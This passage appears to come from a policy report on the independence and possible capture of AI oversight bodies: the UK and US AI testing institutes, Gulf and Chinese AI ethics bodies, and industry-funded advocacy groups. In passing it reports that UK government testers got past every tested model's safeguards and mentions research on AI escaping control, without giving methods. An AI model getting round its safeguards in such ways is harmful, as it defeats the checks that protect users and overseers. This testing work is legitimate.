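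### The 2025 changes of name

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The government said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech and would concentrate on serious threats such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new team on criminal misuse would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. The government also announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services at the same time.

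The institute still studies AI systems that escape human control, a subject many people would consider central to "safety". In July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for research on alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend. According to a December 2025 report, its testers had got past the safeguards of every system they had tried. The institute's leadership now has closer ties to the rest of the government. A former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became interim director in September 2025, and the chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

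The American institute changed more. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its new tasks included evaluating foreign AI systems, opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American companies, and acting as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. That last task is in tension with testing the same companies' products. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that people had expected the center to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but that it kept testing models.

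The US institute's name changed again in autumn 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, after Trump told agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

By then the center had gone through two directors in four months. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, lasted four days in April 2026. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a Commerce official thanked Burns and said the department had decided to go in another direction. Transformer reports that the White House intervened, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, resigned after three months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head, as MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* had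 said he would. The center still had no permanent head in November.

### What the American center may publish

In June 2026 administration officials told the center to pause its public reports on AI models while they carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed sources cited by the *Wall Street Journal* and relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. On June 30 Republican senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

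The Associated Press's November statement that the center had stopped publishing its research was too broad. NIST's list of the center's work includes an item on GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in mid-August, two months after the pause. The list also includes guidance on preparing for incidents and a draft on measuring how much AI helps people do things they otherwise could not, with comments open until February 2027. There seems to be no new report on how a particular American model performed.

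Some of this has an innocent explanation. Anyone can download the Chinese models in question, so the center can test them without permission and publish the results without breaching confidentiality. Even so, an American office is reporting publicly on its country's rivals but not on the companies it was set up to check.

### The White House plan to vet new models

The new executive order followed Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a summary by the lobbying firm BGR, Trump was due to sign one version on May 21 but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after the former White House AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. On June 2 he signed a milder version, which set a review period for new models of up to 30 days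 instead of the 90 in the earlier draft.

The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the vetting in steps:

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which is an intelligence agency, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
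3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
4. The government and the developer choose together which partners get it early.

The order also rules out any mandatory license. It does not mention the center, and it lists NIST, the center's parent agency, only among the bodies that the lead agencies must consult. The threshold concerns only cyberattacks, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside it, unless the final rules are broader than the order.

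People disagreed about how voluntary this was. An analysis in Just Security pointed out that the president could not have imposed a licensing scheme without authority from a new or existing law. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* called the order's benchmark a sturdier foundation for reviewing models than Biden's order had been.

Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an existing power to put export controls on Mythos and Fable, which forced Anthropic to withdraw them from public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, and the administration cleared a broad launch in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* both concluded that the government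 was now in effect licensing models, although the two think tanks are on opposite sides of American politics.

The center had little to do with these decisions. Its staff seem to have tested Anthropic's model days before the withdrawal, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its abilities, but Transformer attributes the outcome to a struggle among advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

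The administration finished its vetting rules in August and kept them secret. They were still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so that article and *The Many Open Questions* are not independent criticisms.

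In October Trump put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of a "Super Intelligence Force" whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter (2026), *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The administration also planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House, where they would report to its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official explained the move by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had been a problem (Reuters (2026), *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally. The auditors promised under the September accord will work for the companies.

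### Dependence on companies

Besides the risk of political direction, an institute could treat developers leniently because it depends on them. This would leave less evidence than an order from the White House.

The institutes most obviously need the companies for access to their models. A developer that disliked an institute's findings could legally hand over its next model late, or not at all. Both institutes also recruit from the companies. Paul Christiano, the American center's head of AI safety, used to lead alignment research on language models at OpenAI. Amazon and Anthropic were among the partners in Britain's £15 million alignment fund. OpenAI has asked American policymakers to give the center more money and support. A company might do that because it wants competent testers or because it prefers a friendly tester to a regulator, and outsiders can't tell which from the request alone.

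The center also relies on outside expertise. The company Scale AI published the first benchmark from its partnership with the center in October 2026, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The benchmark, DualChem, has 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. The government chose the subject, but Scale proposed the partnership. Scale sells testing to governments and companies and would like to build more such tests for federal agencies. Meta, which develops its own AI models, bought 49% of Scale in June 2025.

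Scale's findings were unflattering to the industry, though. It tested about 30 leading models, which were right about half the time, and the best reached 67%. Models usually answered questions even when they recognized that the answer might have a harmful use. Scale's researchers had expected models to refuse more often as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but found no such pattern.

It is also reassuring that the British institute has published unfavourable findings about every system it tested, and OpenAI and Anthropic still give it access and publish its findings. It can probably be frank because developers would rather hear about a flaw from a government tester than from a criminal.

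### Three defensible positions

An elected government is entitled to decide what a public laboratory works on, because voters can remove a minister who chooses badly but not a testing team. A small staff cannot study everything, and Britain has other regulators for discrimination and privacy. There is a reasonable case even for moving the American officials to the White House. They were being ignored where they were, and some people told the Associated Press that being closer to the president could bring the center more prominence and money.

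Critics reply that the renamed institutes protect the public from fewer harms. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, wants testing to also cover matters such as data privacy and the integrity of information. The Congressional Research Service sees American policy shifting from safety, such as building human values into AI, toward security against outside threats like cyberattacks. Testing whether a model can hack a power station does not help someone who is denied a loan by a biased model. Both countries have lost some protection, but in Britain the loss is mostly limited to subjects that ministers openly said they were giving up.

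The third position is that an institute must be close to the companies to be competent. Some of the best evidence for this comes from Hatheway, a critic of that closeness, who writes that nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power is in private hands and that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry. An institute that refused to hire from the companies would have few experienced people left to choose from. This justifies hiring from the companies and asking them for access, but not letting a company decide what the institute publishes.

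### Telling redirection from capture

Since an institute belongs to the government, taking orders from ministers cannot by itself be capture. What matters is whether the orders change the subjects it studies or the answers the public gets. Some facts that outsiders can check would help to tell the two apart:

| What to check | Points to legitimate redirection | Points to capture |
|---|---|---|
| How the public learns of an order | A minister announces it and gives reasons | Someone leaks it |
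| What the order covers | Which risks to study | Which results may appear |
| Whom it affects | All developers, by the same published rule | Favored or disfavored companies |
| What follows a critical finding | The testers keep their posts and their access | Testers leave, access ends or later reports get milder |

Britain does well on the first two criteria, and nothing suggests that it fails the others. On this evidence, the government redirected its institute but did not capture it.

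The American record is worse. Reporters revealed the pause in publication, which restricted results and has lasted at least five months. The vetting rules are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether they treat companies alike. Anthropic's models went offline under export controls, whereas OpenAI received a request, while the administration was also fighting Anthropic in court over military contracts. The Center for American Progress, a harsh critic, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. An unusual ability to find security flaws is a reason to treat a model differently, whoever made it.

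Burns's removal is also ambiguous, because the department never gave its reason. Hostility to one company explains it better than concern about ties to industry, which would also have applied to Christiano, who was still in his post months later.

No evidence has appeared that anyone altered a finding. The American case therefore shows strong political control over what the center may publish, which is a condition for capture by the state, and weaker signs of capture by industry. The two kinds of capture could also combine, since a White House that wanted to protect American AI companies could keep their test results private without any company asking.

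Secrecy about models' hacking abilities can be justified, as can some of Anthropic's cuts to METR's assessment. The administration could still publish the verdicts without the dangerous details, or show the full reports to members of Congress in confidence. If it resumes reporting on American models, including unfavorable reports on companies it likes, the pause will look temporary, as officials said it was.

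A House committee advanced a bill in June 2026 that would write the center into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill would authorize up to $20 million and order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. A statute would make the center harder to abolish, but it would do little about the June order unless it also required the center to publish its results.

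American decisions could also harm Britain's institute, because most of the models it wants to test come from American companies. Conner leaves open whether the secret rules stop developers from sharing unreleased models with foreign governments. If they do, British testers could lose their access even if no company or British minister wanted that.

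## AI ethics and safety bodies sponsored by Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China

Saudi Arabia, the UAE and China all sponsor bodies concerned with the ethics or safety of AI. In the United States, the public learned from a newspaper, which cited unnamed sources, that officials had paused the public reports of the country's AI center. Someone who leaked a similar order in Saudi Arabia, the UAE or China would risk prison, and local newspapers would probably not print it. If a body sponsored by one of these three governments never criticizes its sponsor, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is obeying orders, censoring itself or sincerely agreeing.

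Some of these bodies do not claim to be watchdogs. An organization that openly speaks for its country abroad launders nothing unless listeners mistake it for a check on that country. Four questions help to tell what kind of body each one is:

| Body | Who appoints its leaders? | Who pays? | Can it investigate the state? | Has it ever said no? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riyadh's AI ethics center | The head of the state data authority chairs its board | Normally the host government; it may also take gifts and charge fees | Not among its published tasks | No example in the news it lists |
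| The UAE's AI councils | The country's rulers | The government | No, they make policy for the state | Not their job |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | Unclear; it is a network of existing institutions | No visible budget of its own in 2025 | No sign of it | It approves nothing, so it has nothing to refuse |
| China's ethics review committees | The institution whose research they review | The same institution | Only research projects at that institution | They can refuse, but need not publish decisions |
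| World AI Cooperation Organization | Member governments | Official summaries leave this out | Unlikely, since it stresses national sovereignty | Too new to tell |

### The Riyadh center

In March 2022, Saudi Arabia proposed the International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICAIRE) to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, according to Arab News' *Saudi Arabia unveils International Center for AI Research and Ethics* (2023). The Saudi cabinet approved it in July 2023, and that November UNESCO's General Conference made it one of more than 100 Category 2 centers. These centers work under UNESCO's name but are legally separate from it, and the host government normally pays for them.

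The founding agreement of September 2024 is between the Saudi government, UNESCO and the center itself. Abdullah Alghamdi signed for the government. He is president of the Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which runs the country's AI program, and also chairs the center's board, according to Riyadh Daily's *ICAIRE Classified as UNESCO Category 2 Center*. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs SDAIA's board. SDAIA also represents the country in UNESCO's network of AI supervisors, according to SceneNow's *Saudi Arabia Joins UNESCO Network of AI Supervisory Authorities*. So the head of the agency that both promotes and supervises AI also leads the center that studies its ethics. Iraq's human rights commission has a similar problem because the justice minister heads it.

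The cabinet later approved a statute for the center. MENA Startup Digest's *Saudi Arabia Publishes Statute for Riyadh-Based ICAIRE AI Center* reports that the statute's 23 articles give the center financial and administrative independence and allow it to accept donations and endowments, charge fees and do technical consulting. This income could make the center less dependent on the government, but its most likely consulting clients include the agencies and companies whose systems it would have to criticize. According to the OECD's *The International Center for Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics (ICARE)* (2025), a national contact point told the OECD that SDAIA is responsible for the center.

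UNESCO has some influence over the center. Its standard agreement for such centers gives it a seat on the board and runs for a fixed term, so it could decline to renew. But UNESCO also has a reason not to embarrass the Saudi government, because it relies on that government to host its main event on AI ethics. Its fourth global forum on the subject was due to meet in Riyadh in September 2026, in the same week as SDAIA's AI summit, with SDAIA and the center as joint organizers. Ajel News' *UNESCO chief praises Saudi partnership, welcomes efforts on ethical AI* quotes the director-general, Khaled El-Anany, welcoming the kingdom's efforts.

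The center mostly runs training and events. With Google Cloud and Microsoft, it aims to train 25,000 women in AI by 2027, mainly in developing countries, and in 2024 it ran an AI olympiad with 90 participants from 25 countries. It has also published a multilingual glossary of AI terms, taught more than 350 media professionals about the false statements chatbots make up, and studied the future of Saudi data centers with a Saudi energy research institute. For the Riyadh forum, it planned a research workshop with IRCAI, a UNESCO-backed AI center in Slovenia, which invited papers from anyone in the world. These projects are useful, and none of them requires the center to judge its sponsor.

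A newsroom page under ICAIRE's name lists 12 short items. Half are interviews with the center's president or visits by diplomats and journalists, and none mentions criticism of a Saudi use of AI. This is weak evidence that the center avoids such criticism, which could appear in a longer report or reach officials privately. Middle East AI News' *Saudi cabinet approves ICAIRE statute* calls the center a "soft power play" meant to shape international standards, and the visits are consistent with that description. But countries with a free press also use UNESCO centers for prestige.

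The center bases its programs on UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics, which all three governments adopted and which rules out using AI for mass surveillance or social scoring. It could show its independence by applying that recommendation to SDAIA, which uses cameras and AI to monitor crowds of pilgrims in Mecca. The monitoring has a good purpose, because crowd crushes there have killed many people, but the center could still publish an opinion on how long SDAIA should keep the images and whether the police may search them. Even a mostly favorable opinion would be better evidence of independence than the statute, as long as it contained one recommendation that SDAIA did not want.

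### The Emirates as author and host

The UAE's charter on the development and use of AI, issued in 2024, lists 12 principles, including privacy, human oversight and the avoidance of algorithmic bias. The charter states aims but creates no office to hear complaints that a ministry has broken its principles. Dubai took a similar approach in 2019, when it published AI ethics guidelines with a tool for organizations to assess their own systems.

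In the UAE, the bodies with real influence are councils that make policy. Omar Al Olama, the minister of state for AI, chairs the federal council, which promotes AI in government. Abu Dhabi set up its own council in January 2024 to direct research, infrastructure and investment. Its chair is Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the president's brother, who is also national security adviser and chairs G42, the leading Emirati AI company. He therefore has a say in what the state buys, what the industry sells and what policy allows. "Capture" is the wrong word for this because nobody presents the council as a watchdog, but a citizen could not expect an impartial hearing from it about surveillance.

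In December 2019 the *New York Times* reported that ToTok, a messaging app popular in the Emirates, was a spying tool for the government. The app's makers denied it. A body with the power to inspect the software and publish its findings could have settled the dispute, which mattered to millions of users.

The UAE is more visible as a host. Dubai holds the World Governments Summit every year, and Abu Dhabi's AI university, MBZUAI, has agreed to open a center with the World Economic Forum. According to the Dubai Media Office, the center will bring together government, business, civil society and academia to make the country and region more competitive in AI. There is nothing underhand about that aim, but Emirati civil society will have trouble taking part while activists like Ahmed Mansoor are in prison.

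MBZUAI's sponsorship is less of a concern for its technical work. Its researchers helped create *Do-Not-Answer* (2023), a set of more than 900 questions that a responsible chatbot should decline. Anyone can put the same questions to a model and check the scores, so the value of the result does not depend on who paid for it.

### China's association and the laboratories behind it

China's two activities are harder to separate because the same institutions do both. The China AI Safety and Development Association debuted in February 2025, alongside an international AI summit in Paris. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) explains that the existing safety institutes had left China out of their network, and that the association was China's attempt to gain a place among them.

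*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) is the fullest account of the China AI Safety and Development Association and draws on dozens of interviews. It describes the association as a coalition of existing institutions that mainly represents China abroad and also advises the government. In mid-2025 the association seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, while Britain's AI safety institute had started with £50 million a year and had grown to more than 100 people. The association's website was only in English. Its English name puts "safety" before "development", but its Chinese name reverses the order. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that the association had government support, but it was unclear which department had given it.

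On that evidence, the association serves mostly as a diplomatic point of contact. But its members include some of the world's most outspoken people on AI risk. Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honor, told a Shanghai conference in 2024 that if nobody acts, "we are going to be eliminated". Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences signed a 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A government that mainly wants faster AI growth is unlikely to have scripted these warnings. However, both men were warning about AI itself, which is a safer subject in China than the state's use of it.

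Several member institutions also test models. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and a research academy under the industry ministry have examined, for example, whether models would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Chinese scientists built SALAD-Bench, a public benchmark that covers weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, and Singapore has worked with the Beijing academy to try to break AI systems. Outsiders' willingness to collaborate suggests respect. However, Singer and colleagues caution that the quality and nature of the Chinese tests are sometimes unclear.

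Part of the confusion arises because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require safety assessments that are mainly about politically sensitive content. Some of the institutions test whether models produce content that could harm the national image, as well as whether they help with chemical weapons. A model could therefore earn a good safety score partly by refusing to discuss the government's record. Foreign researchers who use these scores need to know which questions the tests included.

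At the Paris launch, the association's hosts circulated six proposals. They included early warning thresholds for AI that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, more openness about safety research, and help for countries with less expertise. They also called for cooperation against the use of AI by terrorists and "extremist forces". China has defended its mass detentions in Xinjiang as a campaign against terrorism and extremism. None of the proposals dealt with government surveillance.

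### Committees that can refuse

China's ethics review committees, the one Chinese safeguard with formal power to block a project, get much less attention abroad. Since December 2023, universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies that do ethically sensitive research, including on AI, have had to set one up. Each committee needs at least seven members, including experts in ethics or law and people from outside the institution. It can approve a project, ask for changes or reject it. Riskier projects, such as developing algorithms that can mobilize public opinion, need a second review by outside experts.

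These committees resemble the boards that review medical research in many countries, and they share the same weakness, because each institution picks and pays its own reviewers. They may well protect patients and volunteers, but they review research, not the everyday use of a finished product. A laboratory might have to justify an experiment on face recognition to its committee, while a police department that later buys the system would not have to justify using it.

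Company pledges are a second domestic channel. Seventeen Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, have signed safety commitments through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance. CSET's *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* traces the alliance to a group of institutions led by the state's economic planning agency. Firms may take a pledge more seriously when officials back it, but no one in the alliance can hold those officials to any commitments.

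### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai a year later. Eight more had joined by August 2026. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) describes a council of members that makes decisions and a secretariat that carries them out. Its leadership was not yet settled. WAICO's work will include training, sharing technology and, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), harmonizing technical standards.

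WAICO is an organization through which governments cooperate, so it makes little sense to fault it for not investigating them. Its members include Russia, Iran, Myanmar and Belarus, but also Brazil, Senegal and South Africa, so it is not simply a club of autocracies. Saudi Arabia and the UAE were not on the August list. Poorer members have a good reason to join, since other AI institutions have offered them little influence. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, attended the signing, and Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI cannot be left to "a handful of countries or a handful of companies".

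His presence lent the new body some of the UN's standing, although Caixin Global (2026) notes that it operates outside the UN system. SESEC asks whether the body will be pluralist or serve to spread Chinese standards among countries with limited technology of their own. The first disputed standard should help answer that. If members can reject a Chinese proposal and adopt another country's, the organization will be more independent than its host's role suggests.

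### Whether to engage

Supporters of engagement argue that a dangerous AI system could come out of a Chinese laboratory as easily as an American one, and that warning the people who work there requires knowing them. Soviet scientists attended the Pugwash conferences on nuclear weapons with their government's approval, and those talks still helped prepare arms control treaties.

There is also some evidence that foreign contact spreads ideas about AI safety. Singer and colleagues trace a path from the 2023 safety summit in Britain, which China attended, to the association and the company pledges. In April 2025 the Communist Party's Politburo held a study session on AI, and its official summary warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring and emergency response. The order of events does not prove that foreign contact caused these developments, since Chinese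 scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s. A later essay by the same researchers, AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, found that the association still faced obstacles to gaining real influence in China.

Critics worry about what the sponsors get in return. A government that hosts a forum on ethical AI gains prestige from the ministers and professors who attend, and they seldom use the occasion to ask about the host's own surveillance. As with friendly election observers, this prestige probably influences people far away the most. A foreign development official may see UNESCO's name on the Riyadh center and assume that UNESCO vouches for Saudi practice. Chinese government-organized NGOs in Geneva have shown that sponsored participants can also take places from independent ones, though there is no sign that China's AI association has done this.

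The two sides are often talking about different activities. When Singapore and a Beijing laboratory try to make the same model fail, they produce findings that others can check, though few people hear about them. A ministerial ceremony gets wide attention but produces little that others can check. Technical exchange has its own risks, because methods for testing a model can also help to improve it, and the US government has put the Beijing academy on its trade blacklist. Those risks should be weighed project by project, but they have little to do with legitimacy laundering.

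Surveillance is harder to include in safety talks. A safety researcher who insists on discussing Xinjiang may end a conversation about biological weapons without helping anyone in Xinjiang. UNESCO has much less excuse for avoiding the subject, because its members have already agreed in writing that AI should not be used for mass surveillance. It could reasonably require any country that hosts its forum to include a session on that rule, with examples from that country.

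## Industry money in AI research and advocacy groups

The corporate version of a GONGO is the front group, which presents itself as independent although an undisclosed interest funds or directs it. The best-documented example is a research council that American cigarette makers set up in the 1950s. It is so well documented because lawsuits later forced the companies to hand over their internal files.

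### The tobacco council and the universities

In January 1954, after experiments had linked cigarette tar to cancer in mice, the leading cigarette companies placed an advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. They promised to pay for research into smoking and health and to have outside scientists advise on it. The body they created, later named the Council for Tobacco Research, lasted until 1998, when the companies agreed to close it in a legal settlement with American states.

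Tobacco companies openly funded the Council for Tobacco Research but hid how they used it. Much of the money went to sound biology at good universities, but a lot of that work concerned how cancer develops in general, not whether cigarettes cause it. Industry lawyers picked some projects, partly to find scientists who would testify for the companies. The companies then cited the continuing research as a sign that the question was still open, so even honest scientists who published freely could help them sell cigarettes. In 2006 a federal judge ruled that the companies had defrauded the public for decades, partly through the council.

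In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared this history with technology companies' support for universities. Birhane, Angius and colleagues draw on that paper in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026) to explain that sponsors gain a reputation for social responsibility, influence over events and research, and contact with academics who may be useful to them. Companies also pay for doctorates, run joint grant programs and let professors draw a company salary while publishing under their university's name. They also sponsor academic conferences on algorithmic harms, including the one that published Birhane and colleagues' paper, so in that case sponsorship did not keep out a hostile study.

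Tobacco companies wanted to keep one question open, whether smoking causes disease, while technology companies fund work on hundreds of questions, many of them unsettled. But AI researchers depend on the industry in a way that cancer researchers did not. The researcher Meredith Whittaker wrote that AI companies "make the water in which AI research swims." A university could study smoking without a cigarette maker's help, but AI companies control much of the computing power, data and expertise that AI research needs.

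### Twenty-seven mechanisms

Birhane and colleagues tried to map the ways in which AI companies influence regulation. Seven experts met weekly for ten months, discussed news reports and sorted what they found into 27 mechanisms:

| Category | Mechanisms | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct influence on policy | 4 | Lobbying, private meetings with officials, political donations |
| Conflicting involvement | 3 | The revolving door, officials who own shares in companies |
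| Market influence | 4 | Setting standards in a consortium, organizing small firms against a rule |
| Elusion of law | 6 | Ignoring or misreading existing laws, retaliating against whistleblowers |
| Epistemic and discourse influence | 10 | Funding research, hype, ethics washing |

They then found 249 instances of these mechanisms in 100 news articles. The largest group concerned how companies and governments talk about AI, and the next largest involved companies breaking or bending laws on competition, privacy, copyright and labor. Almost half the articles also contained an argument that could justify capture, most often that regulation stifles innovation.

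The total of 249 depends on how the team chose the articles. Team members had already collected 25 of them for their focus on regulation and capture. The other 75 were Reuters reports from the months around three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the first set and 3% of the second. Neither figure measures how common lobbying is, because the first set was weighted toward stories about it and much lobbying never reaches the news.

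The labels were also hard to apply. Two researchers read each article separately and chose exactly the same mechanisms for only 21 of the 100. For another 44 they agreed on at least one, and for 35 they agreed on none. They then discussed every disagreement and dropped any labels they could not agree on. Exact agreement is hard to reach when there are 27 labels and an article can have several, but a different pair of readers might still have reached quite a different total.

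Some of the mechanisms are not capture, if capture means that a body regularly serves those it oversees. For example, a company that ignores a privacy law may harm people, but this doesn't mean the regulator has started working for the company. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure how far capture has gone or how the mechanisms affect regulation. They still urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes further than their counts can support. The list is most useful as a guide to what to look for, though it has no separate entry for groups that conceal their sponsors.

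A company can be heard without such a group, but it lacks a speaker who seems to have no stake in the outcome. Birhane and colleagues cite a study of AI coverage in the *New York Times* in which 67% of quotations came from representatives of technology companies and 6% from civil society.

### OpenAI's child-safety coalition

In 2025 the advocacy group Common Sense Media co-sponsored a California bill to protect children who use chatbots. Lobbyists for OpenAI and other technology companies opposed the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that October. Common Sense Media then proposed a ballot measure, and OpenAI proposed a rival one. Birhane and colleagues list "policy substitution" among the tobacco industry's tactics, and a rival measure fits the term.

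On January 9, 2026, OpenAI and Common Sense Media merged their proposals into the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot* called the merger a surprising turn. OpenAI's support for the measure was therefore public from the beginning. Common Sense Media (2026) said it had written the text. The measure would require companies to check users' ages, keep chatbots from drawing children into simulated romances and give parents more control.

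The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition asked other groups to lend their names. In April 2026 the *San Francisco Standard* reported that OpenAI was the coalition's only funder and that some of the groups had not known. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* repeats the finding that the coalition did not mention OpenAI in its messages to child-safety groups or on its website. Wilkins's *Nonprofit Research Groups Disturbed to Learn That OpenAI Has Secretly Been Funding* reports that at least two organizations withdrew their support. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, discovered OpenAI's role and declined to join.

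A public record confirms that OpenAI sponsored the coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), which the company signed on January 22 and filed with the state of California, includes the words "sponsored by OpenAI" in the coalition's name, so OpenAI had not hidden the sponsorship from the state. It is less clear what the groups knew, because the later articles repeat the *Standard*'s interviews without independently confirming them. Gizmodo asked OpenAI for comment and had received no reply when it published.

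Two smaller pieces of evidence point in different directions. NBC Bay Area described OpenAI and the coalition as separate, reporting that OpenAI was "joining forces with" it, according to the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics' *OpenAI Joins Coalition to Help Keep Kids Safe When Using Artificial Intelligence*. But the coalition's February emails apparently came with a flyer that named OpenAI in small print. Zukas (2026) reports this in *OpenAI Built a Child Safety Coalition*, a hostile post on the blog of a company that sells VPN software, and adds that the small print was gone by March.

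If the *Standard*'s account is right, the coalition acted as a front group toward the organizations it approached, even though its sponsor could be found in state records. Those organizations had good reason to care who the sponsor was. EPIC (2026), a privacy group, joined others in asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure, which they said would limit families' ability to sue. By then, at least seven families had sued OpenAI over teenagers' suicides and psychiatric hospitalizations that they linked to ChatGPT. Gizmodo also reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, heads another company that provides age verification. That is a conflict of interest, but nobody has shown that it shaped the measure.

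OpenAI has also lobbied under its own name. In a later letter to Newsom about another California bill, SB 1119, it described its safeguards for teenagers. Because the governor knew the letter came from OpenAI, he could discount its arguments.

### The charge against Anthropic

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the opposite accusation in October 2025. He said Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that hurt startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). On this view, talk of catastrophe persuades governments to pass rules that only a rich company can follow. Stigler described the same motive in 1971, listing barriers against new competitors among the things an industry wants from the state.

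Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called it "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, chief executive Dario Amodei replied at length in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). He defended the company's support for SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety protocols. The law exempts companies with yearly revenue below $500 million, and Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Amodei added that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers, so harming them would make no sense.

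The exemption is a strong answer to the charge about startups. Anthropic's revenue was then about $7 billion a year, 14 times the threshold, so the law applied to Anthropic but not to the small companies Sacks was defending. The charge would be stronger if it concerned large rivals, because Anthropic already published its safety protocols and a law requiring this would have changed little for it. But OpenAI and Google had published protocols too, so the advantage was probably small.

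Anthropic's record on an earlier, stricter California bill gives mixed evidence. Amodei told KQED that the company had "mixed feelings" about the bill because its precise tests might quickly go out of date (*SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*). A company that wanted the heaviest possible rules would have been more enthusiastic, but preferring a lighter law also suited Anthropic, since it would have had to obey either one.

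Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after leaving the government. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the exchange that followed. In a post defending the company, Amodei wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading companies, itself included, and favor smaller ones. He also said he wanted to leave room for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Sacks then warned that a regulatory agency would make AI models wait in long queues for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage against China.

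Capture in Carpenter and Moss's strict sense also requires intent. The closest thing to evidence of intent is the investor Gavin Baker's claim that trusted contacts had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the world's only private company. Anthropic's communications chief called this "complete and utter nonsense". The claim is secondhand and would prove little even without the denial. Sacks himself comes from an industry that invests in startups and would gain from lighter rules.

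Kahn says that big restaurant chains find safety rules easier to follow than small restaurants do, but that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants and the public is better off with inspections. Carpenter and Moss would call this weak capture at most. Whether AI is similar depends on the rule. A duty to publish a document hardly affects new competitors, but an expensive test before every release could keep some out.

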